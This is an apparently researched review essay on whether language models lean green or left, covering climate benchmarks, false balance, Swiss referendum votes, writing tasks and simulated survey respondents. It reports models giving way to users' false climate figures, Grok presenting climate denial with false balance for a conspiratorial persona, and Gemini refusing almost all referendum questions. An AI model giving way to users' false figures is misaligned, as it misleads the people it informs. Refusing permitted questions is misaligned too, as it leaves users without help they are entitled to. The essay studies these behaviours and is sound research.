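Language models get the basic facts about climate change right. *EcoEval*, a 2025 benchmark by Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes, tested eight models on 20 simple yes-or-no questions about climate change, and each model answered between 90 and 100 percent correctly. Their answers to numerical questions were less stable. The models shifted toward a false figure in 32 percent of cases when the user claimed half the true value, and in 19 percent when the user claimed double. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 nano shifted most often.

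Models have limited ability to judge how sure scientists are about climate claims. In *Can LLMs Accurately Assess Human Confidence in Climate Statements?*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 statements from the latest reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with the confidence level the panel's experts gave each one. Models could identify these levels with reasonable but limited accuracy. A later evaluation of four newer models on expert-rated climate statements found an accuracy of about 51 percent, according to *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Schäfer, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The same review describes research in which models' answers about climate scored better on clarity, style and tone than on accuracy, completeness and the treatment of uncertainty.

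Random errors of this kind would not make a model's answers greener, but errors in one direction could. Tamang found that GPT models generally assigned more confidence to the IPCC's statements than the panel itself did. A model that only reported the literature would have matched the panel's confidence, so knowledge cannot explain this part of the gap.

The difference may come from the text models are trained on. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, compared about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from the IPCC's six assessment reports and ten large American and British news outlets. Claims shifted toward the more severe end of what the source reported, first in the IPCC's own summaries and then in the press, but stayed within the ranges the panel accepts. Most of the shift came from emphasising the higher figures in a range. Left-leaning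 and right-leaning outlets shifted claims in much the same way.

A model that learned mainly from summaries and news would therefore give more alarming answers than one that learned from the full reports, even if no one had a political motive. The finding also partly supports Germans who agree that much about climate change is exaggerated, if they are thinking of headlines and not the IPCC. Galiani and colleagues used language models to score the claims, which is a weakness because Tamang's result suggests that such models may misjudge them.

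Critics of mainstream climate science object that models repeat the consensus without checking it. *AI models and their “knowledge” of climate change* (2026), a post on the blog of the climatologist Judith Curry, argues that models cite a consensus of over 99 percent because the phrase is so common in sources such as Wikipedia, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The post is probably right about where the answer comes from, but the answer can still be correct even though models, like most people who know the figure, haven't counted the papers themselves.

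The objection is stronger against the green answers on values. Hausfather accepts that a model's "consensus" is only the answer that the data and later training make most probable, not a vote of experts. Environmental agencies and campaign groups often publish facts and recommendations in the same paragraph. A model that learns the facts from such text could easily learn the recommendations too. Its knowledge and a green lean would then have the same source, so showing that the model is well informed would not rule out a lean.

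Two results from outside climate science also count against a pure knowledge account. Reward models trained only to prefer true statements leaned left on labour unions as well as on climate and energy, and knowledge of climate and energy science can't explain the lean on unions. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of German party politics, measured separately what ChatGPT knew and which statements it rejected. ChatGPT disproportionately rejected statements related to the right-wing AfD, even where it lacked the relevant knowledge. It did so although it knew more about the two right-wing parties in the test than about the two left-leaning ones. ChatGPT's knowledge therefore did not determine what it rejected, but the study leaves open whether the cause was a bias against the AfD or an imitation of people's habit of challenging controversial claims.

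### The instruction to use the best information

The German benchmark prompted models to judge statements by the best information available. The German respondents received no such instruction and only stated how far they agreed. So a model and a person with the same knowledge and values might still give different answers.

The instruction probably affects the four kinds of statement differently. For an empirical statement, it calls for a factual judgement, whereas a person annoyed by new heating rules might agree that climate change is exaggerated just to express that annoyance. For an evaluative statement, it implies that an informed answer exists, which may lead the model to repeat recommendations from sustainability reports. For an emotional statement, there is no information to consult, so the model has to reinterpret the question or pick an answer on some other basis.

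The instruction to use the best information is defensible, because many people consult chatbots for information and a benchmark should resemble real use. But it also makes the knowledge explanation more likely to hold for this benchmark than for chatbots in general. A model that reports the literature when given this instruction may not do so when a user simply asks for its view.

The size and even the direction of the effect are unknown, because "best information" could also make a model more cautious. Kunkel and colleagues do not report a run without this sentence. Researchers could test the models with and without it and show it to a random half of a human sample. If the people who read it also gave greener answers, the instruction would explain part of the gap between models and the public.

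### Two sides of a settled question

A model that reports the literature should also keep to the consensus when a user doubts it. The opposite fault is false balance, presenting an established finding and its fringe rejection as comparably credible. Kunkel and colleagues list false balance among the known weaknesses of language models, but the work they cite for it, by Zhao and colleagues (2026), is about security flaws in programs that optimise prompts.

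In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested directly for false balance. The study collected more than 100,000 responses about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Some prompts asked about an established fact, such as the human cause of warming since 1950, and others stated a common myth as the user's own belief. The prompts presented the user as neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

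At every level of user scepticism, the replies scored near 0 for false balance and near 3 for fidelity to the consensus, on scales from 0 to 3. Because these scores hardly moved, Cheon also measured how often the replies used phrases that assert a consensus. On climate, Llama's rate rose from 0.066 with the neutral user to 0.185 with the strongly sceptical one. Qwen's rose by 0.054 and Mistral's barely changed. Llama did not use more hedging or two-sided phrases. When a judge compared pairs of Llama's replies, it rated the reply to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6 percent of pairs, modestly more than half.

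This fits the knowledge view well. In the political tests described earlier, a model's answers could shift far to the right when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. In the climate tests, none of the three models moved toward a sceptical user's position in a single exchange. Models may therefore treat settled science differently from contested policy. However, the two sets of tests used different models, and Cheon left a third group of statements, about values, out of the main results. Comparing factual and value-laden statements within each model would have tested the idea directly.

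The models were less steady in longer conversations. As scepticism about climate change grew over five turns, ending in conspiracy theories, Llama asserted facts less strongly (by 0.38 points) but corrected myths more strongly (by 0.50). On vaccines, it corrected myths slightly less strongly even in a single exchange.

A model's answers can also be steady for reasons other than knowledge. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones by a model's internal activity. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72 percent of the time for Mistral. Mistral's answers may have stayed with the consensus only because the user's doubt had little effect on its internal activity. All three are small, older models, and Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B were among those that failed the reliability checks in the German benchmark.

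*Just Asking Questions* (2025) audited how seven chatbots responded to questions about conspiracy theories, including the claim that someone had engineered Hurricane Milton. All the chatbots tended to counter the theories with facts, but the ordinary and "Fun Mode" versions of Grok also showed false balance, presenting both sides in a way that lent the theories some credence.

### Four yardsticks for the same answer

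Whether a model's pro-environment answer counts as biased depends on what researchers compare it with. One such answer is to strongly disagree that Germany needs more economic growth even if it harms the environment.

Most studies in this field measure bias against the views of the general public. The best reasons for this are that pollsters have measured public opinion and that a product used by millions arguably shouldn't pull people away from what they think without good cause. By this standard, the model's answer agrees with the majority, since only a minority of Germans want such growth, but it is stronger than the average person's. But the public can be wrong about facts, and its views change, as German attitudes did between 2018 and 2024. The same answer would also be skewed by a different amount in each of the countries that Locatelli and colleagues compared their models with.

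Relevant experts are the natural standard for judging facts because they are more likely than anyone else to be right. On the growth statement, however, they can only correct the model's premises, for example if it assumed that all growth increases emissions. They have no special authority on how much environmental harm a country should accept for higher incomes, so comparing the model's answer with theirs cannot show whether it is right. An ecologist and an economist might answer differently, and a survey of either profession would reflect its members' values as well as their knowledge.

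A third possible standard is balance between political sides, which underlies some official neutrality rules. There is a good case for it on questions of value, where citizens disagree and a company that serves all of them has no mandate to choose. The model's answer fails this standard because it takes one side outright. A mild answer would also fail, because the German scale has no midpoint and so doesn't allow a balanced reply.

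The same standard produces false balance when it is applied to facts. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes a version of Grok that gave weight to fringe views on climate, which the climate scientist Andrew Dessler called old arguments not worth repeating. When a reporter asked about the change, Grok replied that xAI had tried to make it "politically neutral". A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence of what the company did, but the climate answers are still an example of false balance on a settled question. The fault was apparently temporary, since Hausfather later found that Grok gave accurate climate answers with surprising consistency.

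The last standard for judging a model's answers is the user's own values. It suits personal advice, because someone deciding how to live or vote needs an answer that serves their goals and not those of the average German. The model's answer on growth would then be right for a committed environmentalist and wrong for an economic liberal, and it could not be judged for an anonymous user. But a model has to guess the user's values and may adjust the facts to fit them. In the test with a conspiratorial persona mentioned earlier, Grok called the climate crisis "uncertain", according to the AI Incident Database. ChatGPT also named climate disinformers to this user, but warned that credible scientists dispute their claims, and Meta AI gave both personas much the same answer. ChatGPT and Meta AI thus show that a model can take account of a user's outlook, or ignore it, without misrepresenting the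 science.

The benchmark should depend on the statement. Expert evidence should decide the question of the threat to Germany, and a gap between model and public there is not a fault in the model. On growth, comparing a model with the public can show how far the model leans, but not that either is mistaken. A single green score averages the two kinds of gap, so readers can't tell which one produced it.

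### A test that would separate knowledge from values

Researchers could start by scoring each kind of statement separately, using answers Kunkel and colleagues have already collected. If the models score higher than the public mainly on statements about the threat to Germany and about exaggeration, that would support the knowledge view. If the gap is just as large on statements about growth and living standards, knowledge explains at most part of it.

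A proper test would need new questions and two human groups, experts and the public. For the factual part, the statements collected by Lacombe and colleagues already have expert ratings, so researchers would only have to put them to the models and a sample of the public. The test should include false claims that overstate the danger as well as ones that understate it. On the usual questions the accurate answer is also the green one, so a well-informed model and a model that prefers green answers would respond alike. Their answers could differ on a claim such as "climate change will make Germany uninhabitable by 2050", which a well-informed model will reject but a model with a green lean may accept or judge too leniently.

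For the evaluative part, the researchers would ask the models, the experts and the public about growth, living standards and taxes. They could then compare each model with members of the public who scored as well on the factual questions. If these people answer like the model, its green positions may be what informed people tend to choose. If a wide gap remains, the model's values differ from those of equally informed citizens. Well-informed people also differ from others in education, income and politics, so the comparison would have to adjust for these.

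No existing study combines human respondents with tests of both the models' environmental knowledge and their policy choices. Kunkel and colleagues had a large human sample but did not test the models' knowledge of the environment. Lechtenbörger and colleagues tested the same eight models on both facts and policy, but had no human respondents. For the policy test, they asked each model to design a climate policy by adjusting 16 settings, such as taxes on different fuels, but did not state what the policy should achieve. The models generally chose settings that would cut emissions, with exceptions on bioenergy, nuclear power and population growth. This is weak evidence about the models' values, because most people would take a request for a "climate policy" to mean one that limits climate change. A better prompt would ask for an energy or tax policy and let the model decide how much weight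 to give the climate.

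## The view that models prefer cautious environmental policy

Some researchers argue that models typically endorse green goals but favour modest measures and existing arrangements when asked for a solution or a decision. For example, a model can agree that people should use fewer resources but recommend little more than public education when asked what to do about it. The carbon prices in the German benchmark fit this view, since most are below the official estimate of the damage. If this view is right, a high score on an environmental questionnaire is a poor guide to the policies a model would support. The evidence on proposed solutions is fairly consistent but hard to interpret, and the evidence from votes on actual policies is mixed.

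### The solutions chatbots propose

Hamish van der Ven, who studies sustainable business at the University of British Columbia, published the best-known study with colleagues in *Environmental Research Letters* in 2025. According to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), three researchers each gave four chatbots 14 prompts about each of nine environmental problems, including climate change, deforestation, soil erosion and marine plastic pollution, which produced 1,512 answers. The prompts covered what each problem is, the evidence for it, and its causes, consequences and possible solutions. The chatbots were OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Instant and Claude 2, so the researchers could compare the two companies and an older and a newer model from each.

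The researchers coded the answers against a list of biases they had compiled from earlier studies. They also counted words. To measure responsibility, for example, they asked who causes a problem, who is most responsible for it and whether the chatbot could give specific names, then counted the actors in the replies.

The chatbots tended to propose incremental solutions. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven writes that they favoured sustainable technology, public awareness and education, and avoided ideas such as dismantling colonialism or rethinking endless economic growth. They blamed governments far more often than businesses or financial organisations, and also looked to governments for solutions. They rarely mentioned investors as either a cause or a solution.

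Almost none of the answers used the term "environmental justice". The chatbots often described Indigenous peoples as vulnerable to environmental problems, but seldom mentioned women or Black communities. They relied mainly on quantitative Western science and gave little space to local and Indigenous knowledge. *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reports a similar result for conservation. In van der Ven's study, the newer chatbots were as biased as the older ones, but all four are now several generations old.

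### Whether modest advice is a bias

Van der Ven calls the chatbots' solutions "drastically out of sync with the timeline required to avert environmental crises". The charge of bias therefore depends partly on the premise that modest measures are too slow. Someone who thinks carbon pricing and cheap clean technology can cut emissions fast enough could find the same answers sensible.

It is also unclear which measures count as modest. Van der Ven lists wider use of sustainable technology among the soft changes. The Daily Climate's summary of the same study, *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*, gives large-scale investment in renewable energy as an example of ambitious action. A chatbot that recommends building wind and solar farms quickly would be cautious by van der Ven's standard but bold by The Daily Climate's.

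Part of the criticism doesn't depend on opposing gradual reform. Van der Ven told Anthropocene that the chatbots recommended public awareness and education despite overwhelming evidence that awareness doesn't work. If that is correct, the chatbots are wrong about what solves environmental problems.

Leaving out proposals to end economic growth is a different matter, because growth is partly a question of values. An answer that claims to survey the options should still include these proposals, since they have serious advocates. But the same caution may also lead models to omit proposals from the other side, such as abolishing national climate targets. A fair test of balance would cover omissions in both directions.

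The study also has no human benchmark. The researchers compared the chatbots' answers with a list of possible biases, not with how the public, environmental scientists or textbooks answer the same questions. Most people asked how to solve soil erosion would probably not mention colonialism either. The results show what the chatbots left out, but not whether they are more cautious than the people who might otherwise have answered.

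In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared the solutions that tuned models name with those from the corresponding base models, which let them study the range of solutions without deciding in advance which ones are needed. Each of the 29 models answered 64 versions of a request to describe, for example, the most promising concrete solution to the climate crisis in one sentence. The researchers collected 50 replies to each version and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. They report that models' answers become more alike and that specialised models, such as one trained to answer climate questions, can help preserve a wider range.

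A narrower range of answers is not necessarily more cautious. Peter and colleagues note that tuning can narrow a model's answers by making them more accurate, and that their method does not measure the quality of the solutions. Asking for the single best solution also tends to elicit the most common answer.

Vague advice can look like caution too. *Sci2Pol* (2025) compares policy briefs written by models and by experts. In an example about fossil fuel subsidies, Google's Gemma 3 12B generated advice to "build public support" and "prioritize durable reforms". The expert brief recommended starting with the most damaging fuels, especially coal, and named measures such as investment in public transport and fuel-efficiency rules. The model's advice is compatible with abolishing subsidies next year or in 30 years, so it is hard to call it modest or radical. This single example doesn't show how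 common such vagueness is.

### Swiss referendums

Asking models to vote on specific proposals avoids some of these problems, because a vote is clear and parties provide a benchmark. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave models both a Swiss voting advice application and a series of real referendums. The benchmark was six parties, listed here from left to right: the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals, the Centre, the FDP (a centre-right liberal party) and the Swiss People's Party.

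The application, Smartvote, had 75 questions for the 2023 parliamentary election, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler left out eight questions about dividing a budget. The other 67 had four possible answers, "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no", which count as 100, 75, 25 and 0. Barmettler compared 66 models with 184 elected members of the lower house of parliament.

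All 66 models fell in a narrow region to the left of the average member of parliament. On a map of the two main dimensions of disagreement in parliament, their average position was nearest the Green Liberals and the Centre. When Barmettler compared answers question by question, the models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the People's Party. They leaned left in nine of 13 policy areas, including the environment. The exceptions were democracy and media, security, foreign policy and ethics.

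For the second test, Barmettler used 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine leading models received the official information the government sends to voters and had to answer yes or no. The main results use a short German summary, but Barmettler also tested longer texts and the other three national languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98 percent of the time with the German summaries, which left eight models. Barmettler counted a model as agreeing with a party if its answer matched the party's official recommendation.

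Barmettler then calculated, for each model, the rank correlation between a party's place from left to right and the model's agreement with it. The correlation is −1 if agreement falls with every step to the right and 1 if it rises with every step. The average was −0.77 on Smartvote and 0.34 on the referendums. From Smartvote to the referendums, agreement fell by 37 points with the Social Democrats, 33 with the Greens and 6 with the FDP. The models agreed slightly more with the Social Democrats than with the Centre on Smartvote, but 22 points more with the Centre on the referendums. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception and agreed most with the Green Liberals both times.

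Agreement generally peaked at the Centre and the FDP, and none of the eight correlations for the referendums was statistically significant, so the positive correlation doesn't mean that the models became right-wing. The direction of the change is more certain, because all eight models moved the same way, which would happen less than once in a hundred times if each had been equally likely to move left or right.

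The models nevertheless voted very differently from one another.

| Model | Voted yes | Matched the referendum result | Same answer in all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 85% | 83% |
| Command A | 50% | 79% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 73% | 58% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 17% | 71% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 70% | 81% |
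| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 60% | 83% |

Grok voted no on about 94 percent of the proposals and Mistral on about 83 percent. Barmettler classed 23 proposals as progressive and 17 as conservative. Grok rejected 91 percent of the progressive proposals and 94 percent of the conservative ones, while Mistral rejected 78 and 88 percent, respectively. Both models opposed change from either side, which fits caution much better than a right-wing bias.

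### The climate and energy votes

Barmettler reports only totals for the 48 votes, but for those totals to be consistent, 22 proposals must have passed and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 must have voted yes on all 22. These include the 2023 climate protection law, which commits Switzerland to net zero emissions by 2050, and a 2024 law to expand renewable electricity.

In the same period, Swiss voters rejected a 2021 carbon dioxide law that included a levy on air tickets, and in 2024 they rejected an initiative to protect biodiversity. In 2025 they rejected an initiative that would have required the economy to stay within planetary limits after ten years, and another that would have taxed very large inheritances to pay for climate measures. Of all the proposals voters rejected, on any subject, GPT-5.4 voted yes on only one, so it must have opposed at least three of these four.

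GPT-5.4 therefore supported a climate target and more renewable power but opposed most measures that would have imposed new costs or limits. The view predicts this pattern, but a model that had only memorized the results would have voted almost the same way.

### What could explain the shift to the centre

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two models that matched the results most often, may well have remembered them. Each matched 12 of the 13 votes in which the winning side got no more than 55 percent, and such close results are hard to predict from a summary of the proposal. Both models also gave nearly the same answers in all four languages, as one would expect if they were recalling a fact. Even Grok and Mistral, which rarely voted yes, did so only for proposals that passed.

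Barmettler argues that memory cannot explain the shift, because knowing a result does not determine which party a model agrees with. But a centrist party is usually on the winning side more often than a left-wing party, so a model that repeats remembered results will tend to agree more with the centrist party.

Barmettler also checked whether models matched a smaller share of results for votes held after their release. The share fell from 80 to 75 percent for Command A and from 75 to 62.5 percent for Llama, but each later figure is based on only eight votes. Neither model is among those most likely to have relied on memorized results.

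Memory of the outcomes doesn't explain every model's answers. DeepSeek matched the outcome of only 70 percent of the votes but agreed with the Centre on 88 percent and with the Swiss government on 89 percent. It may lean centrist or tend to side with the government, and both lead to nearly the same votes.

For Grok and Mistral, the mix of proposals matters. Suppose the left supported all 23 progressive proposals and opposed all 17 conservative ones, and the right did the reverse. A model that always voted no would agree with the left on 17 votes and with the right on 23, so it would look somewhat right-wing even though it ignored the proposals' content. The eight models may therefore have moved in the same direction for different reasons.

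The change of answer scale is a weaker objection. On Smartvote, Barmettler's formula counts "rather yes" and "rather no" as 75 percent agreement, whereas opposite votes in a referendum count as no agreement, so agreement should be lower on the referendums. The formula also favours parties that give mild answers, and these tend to be in the centre. They lose this advantage when every answer is yes or no, so the change of scale should have moved the models away from the centre. The models moved towards the centre, so either the change of scale had the opposite effect or something else outweighed it.

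Barmettler's preferred explanation is that Smartvote asks about principles, while a referendum presents the model with a concrete proposal and its costs. The details of the two tests do not support this very well. Smartvote also asks about concrete proposals, such as a minimum wage of 4,000 francs. Its prompts contained arguments for and against each proposal, while the short referendum summaries did not. Longer referendum texts with both sides' arguments made little difference, except that Grok voted yes somewhat more often. Six of the eight models voted yes on 45 to 65 percent of the proposals, so they were not generally opposed to change.

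Another explanation is that Smartvote and the referendums covered different policies, and models could be further left on the subjects in Smartvote. To rule this out, a researcher would have to give the models the same proposals in both formats, preferably ones that nobody had voted on when the models were trained.

The small number of models matters most for Barmettler's claim that a model's position on Smartvote doesn't predict its referendum votes. The correlation was −0.25, but a real relationship would be hard to detect with eight models that gave very similar Smartvote answers.

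A model's caution can also depend on the language of the questions. Mistral voted yes on 17 percent of the proposals in German and on 82 percent of those it answered in Romansh. Its refusal to answer 42 percent of the Romansh questions inflates the second figure, but half of its votes varied across languages. Calling Mistral cautious would therefore be misleading without specifying that this applies to its answers in German.

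### Motions in three parliaments

If concrete decisions made models centrist, models should also look centrist when they vote on parliamentary motions. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote for or against 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They removed each motion's introduction, which often contains persuasive language, and kept only the part that proposes an action.

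The models agreed most with left-wing and green parties in the Netherlands and Norway and with left-wing parties in Spain, and least with the conservative and far-right parties. Most models were also less willing to support the same motion when the prompt attributed it to a right-wing party. Asking models to decide on real proposals therefore does not always remove the left lean.

However, the models Chen and colleagues tested differ considerably from Barmettler's. Most had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the two from OpenAI were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues got the same overall pattern when they reworded the prompt, but rewording would not reveal a tendency to agree with any proposal, which Ceron and colleagues filtered out.

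The size of the lean depends on the measure, as it did on Smartvote. Chen and colleagues also used the votes to place models on two scales that political scientists use to rate parties. One runs from green, alternative and libertarian values to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones. In the Netherlands, the green and progressive parties score around 1 or 2 on it, while the models scored around 5 or 6, close to more moderate parties. So models can vote with green parties more often than with others and still be far less green than those parties overall.

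### From ticking a box to writing a text

Most people ask chatbots to explain or write something, and seldom to choose whether they agree with a statement. Röttger and colleagues showed early on that models can take opposite positions in the two tasks. For each of the Political Compass Test's 62 propositions, they asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to take a clear side in a realistic piece of writing, such as a blog post. They used ten versions of the request and compared the majority position with the majority position from multiple-choice prompts.

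When the task changed from multiple choice to writing, GPT-3.5 went from agreeing to disagreeing on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23. Neither model went from disagreeing to agreeing on any. This suggests that the multiple-choice format made the models more likely to agree with any statement, or that the writing task made them more likely to object. On economic questions, about two thirds of GPT-3.5's changes and 70 percent of Mistral's were from a left-wing answer to a right-wing one. Barmettler's eight models also moved to the right when the task changed. The GPT-3.5 and Mistral versions tested are now obsolete.

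*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* defends the fixed format by citing research in which models leaned the same way on many different questionnaires. This is good evidence that the lean does not depend on one questionnaire, but it does not establish that the lean will carry over to other kinds of tasks.

Models also show some political bias when they respond to realistic writing requests. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,000 such requests with 212 political issues. Eight models from late 2024 wrote the texts, and another model classified each text as supportive, neutral or critical of the issue. On 17 of the 20 issues with suitable voter data, all the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters. "Environmental sustainability" and "the reduction of carbon emissions" were among the five issues that GPT-4o-mini supported most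 one-sidedly.

These two issues are goals that people may share even if they disagree about petrol taxes. The result supports the claim that models endorse green principles in their writing as well as in questionnaires, but it doesn't show whether they support strict measures.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the summer before Sweden's September 2026 election. The researchers gave the models 77 writing tasks on 107 issues, including specific policy measures. They framed each issue neutrally, positively and negatively, and collected 148,302 responses. Most of the issues came from Swedish voting advice applications, so the researchers could compare the responses with the positions of the eight parties in parliament.

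Under the neutral prompts, all six models were closest to the Social Democrats, although Grok was almost as close to the conservative Moderates. After correction for multiple comparisons, no model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically significant margin. Chalmers University of Technology's summary of the study, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), treats Grok as the exception because of its texts on migration, crime and gender. The contrast with *IssueBench* may be partly due to differences between the two countries' parties. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that Swedish politics is generally further left than American politics, so the same text could be left of centre in the United States and near the centre in Sweden.

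The method also tends to place models in the middle. The researchers scored each text from −2 (complete opposition) to 2 (complete support) and each party's position as −2, −1, 1 or 2. A perfectly neutral text scores 0, so it is one or two points from every party and closest to those with the mildest positions. This matters most for GPT, whose texts were mostly neutral on 77 of the 107 issues. A model that writes supportive texts about left-wing and right-wing proposals alike would also be about equally far from many parties.

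The prompts encouraged such support. One example of a neutral prompt was for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which almost requires an argument in favour. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals under the neutral prompts. The models were able to write critical texts, since the negative prompts produced them at least 97 percent of the time. The classifier's scores for the texts are also uncertain, because the researchers had not yet finished checking the classifier against human coders.

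Fifteen of the issues concern climate, the environment and energy. They include goals, such as zero emissions by 2045, and measures, such as taxes on meat, flights, petrol and diesel. If models prefer cautious policy, their texts should support the emissions target more strongly than the taxes. Bruinsma and colleagues do not report results for these issues separately, but their data would allow the comparison. This would test the view more directly than any test published so far, although the leading prompts would probably inflate the models' apparent support for the taxes.

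The Swedish results cast doubt on the idea that some models are inherently cautious. Mistral Large 2512 was tested in both the Swiss and the Swedish study. It voted against 83 percent of the Swiss proposals, but on 31 of the 107 Swedish issues most of its texts argued only in favour, and on none did most argue only against. The contrast was even larger for Grok, which voted against 94 percent of the Swiss proposals but wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour on 50 Swedish issues, though the two studies used different versions of Grok. The proposals also differed between the studies, but this is unlikely to explain such a reversal. The difference in task probably explains it, because the models had to vote on proposals in the Swiss study and write about them in the Swedish one.

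Asking for a party recommendation can produce yet another result. Danish researchers report that chatbots tend to favour certain parties when giving voting advice (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, 2026). In 2024, Röttger and colleagues advised researchers to limit claims about a model's opinions to the setting they had tested. For environmental policy, this means testing separately whether a model agrees with green statements, how it votes on climate laws and which solutions it recommends.

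## Whether models portray the climate opinions of social groups correctly

Some researchers and government agencies already rely on models to describe what people think. Polls are expensive and fewer people answer them than before, whereas simulated respondents cost little, don't get tired and can answer questions that no pollster has asked yet.

US agencies have to invite comments on projects that affect the environment, and they can receive thousands. At least seven federal agencies used AI tools to analyse public comments in 2024, according to Kim, Wang and colleagues' *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025). The Department of Energy, for example, has a tool that picks out the separate comments in a letter and sorts them into categories. Former officials warn in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal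 Risks for Federal Agencies* that courts may overturn decisions made with the help of AI.

When a model portrays a group's climate opinions, its answer has to match what the group's members told pollsters. A wrong portrayal is therefore a different fault from giving a pro-environmental answer by default. Users can disagree with a pro-environmental answer, but if a wrong portrayal misleads an official about a group's views, the group's members may never find out.

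The studies below test simulated respondents rather than summaries of comments, so they are only indirect evidence about the agencies' tools. Software that summarises a letter has the writer's own words and doesn't have to infer their views from their age and race. A model that stereotypes a group could therefore still summarise that group's letters well.

### What a model needs to know about a person

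Lee, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the 2017 and 2021 rounds of Climate Change in the American Mind, a national survey. Some prompts contained only demographic facts, such as "You are a Black female aged between 30-44". Others added how important the person found global warming, how often they discussed it and whether they knew of the scientific consensus.

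Given only demographics, the models predicted that nearly everyone in the United States believed global warming is happening, when only about 73 percent of adults did, according to George Mason University's summary of the study (2024). Adding attitudes brought the answers much closer to the survey, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. With both kinds of information, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 53 to 91 percent, depending on the question. The models reproduced presidential votes well even without the attitudes, so accuracy on a familiar political question does not guarantee accuracy on climate.

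The improvement is less useful than it looks because the prompt reveals part of the answer. Someone who finds global warming important almost certainly believes that it is happening. A researcher would also need a survey to learn those attitudes. Kim and colleagues left them out for these reasons.

### Simulating 978 Americans

In a separate paper from the conference abstract described earlier, Kim and colleagues used the December 2024 round of the same survey. They told a model each of 978 respondents' age, race, gender, education, income, ideology, party, region and whether they were religious, then asked for that person's answers to 20 climate questions. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 14B. Newer models have since surpassed all six.

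For each answer, the researchers scored the simulated and real responses from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most concerned, and subtracted the real score from the simulated one. A positive gap means that the model overstated the person's concern. They then used a regression to estimate how the gap changes with each trait when the other traits stay the same.

Very conservative respondents are 0.177 less concerned than moderates who are otherwise alike. In the models' answers, the difference is 0.254, which is 0.077 too large. The coefficient of −0.077 for very conservative respondents reflects this excess.

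The table gives the same comparison for other groups. Small mismatches in the last column are due to rounding.

| Group and comparison | Real difference | Simulated difference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 0.043 | 0.021 | −0.021 |
| Black, compared with White | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.030 |
| Religious, compared with not religious | −0.039 | −0.021 | 0.018 |
| Very liberal, compared with moderate | 0.115 | 0.097 | −0.018 |
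| Liberal, compared with moderate | 0.091 | 0.061 | −0.029 |
| Conservative, compared with moderate | −0.121 | −0.111 | 0.010 |
| Very conservative, compared with moderate | −0.177 | −0.254 | −0.077 |

The size of these effects is a little uncertain. Kim and colleagues say they divided each answer by the length of its own scale, but their published variances fit only if they divided every answer by five steps, even for questions with three or four options. If they did the same in the regression, a coefficient of 0.077 means about 0.4 of a step on a four-option question rather than 0.2.

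### Do models make unconcerned groups look more concerned?

Kim and colleagues' main claim is that models pull groups toward the middle, so that less concerned groups look more concerned and more concerned groups look less so. The table supports this for women, liberals and, more weakly, religious people, whose real differences from the comparison group shrink in the simulation. It contradicts the claim for very conservative people, the least concerned group in the table, whom the models pushed further from the middle. The real distance between very liberal and very conservative people is 0.29 and the simulated distance is 0.35, so the models exaggerated the political divide over climate by about a fifth.

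The coefficients only compare groups with one another, so they do not show that the models made every very conservative American less green than in reality. On 16 of the 20 questions, the average simulated answer was greener than the average real one. For White very conservative respondents, the average gap was only −0.011, so the models were nearly right about them. The green skew in default answers seems to carry over to simulated Americans in general, but not to those whose profile includes the words "very conservative".

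The models also differed in how they portrayed conservatives. Relative to moderates, Llama 3 overstated how green conservatives are by 0.075, while GPT-5 understated it by 0.027. A polling firm that switched from one model to the other would record a change in conservatives' climate opinions even if those opinions had stayed the same.

### Less variety than real people

Variance compression means that simulated answers differ from one another less than real people's answers do. Kim and colleagues measured it for each question by dividing the variance of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. On average, the simulated answers had 27.9 percent less variance. They had about half the variance of the real answers on three questions, including the one about scientific consensus, but 13.5 percent more on the question about regulating carbon dioxide.

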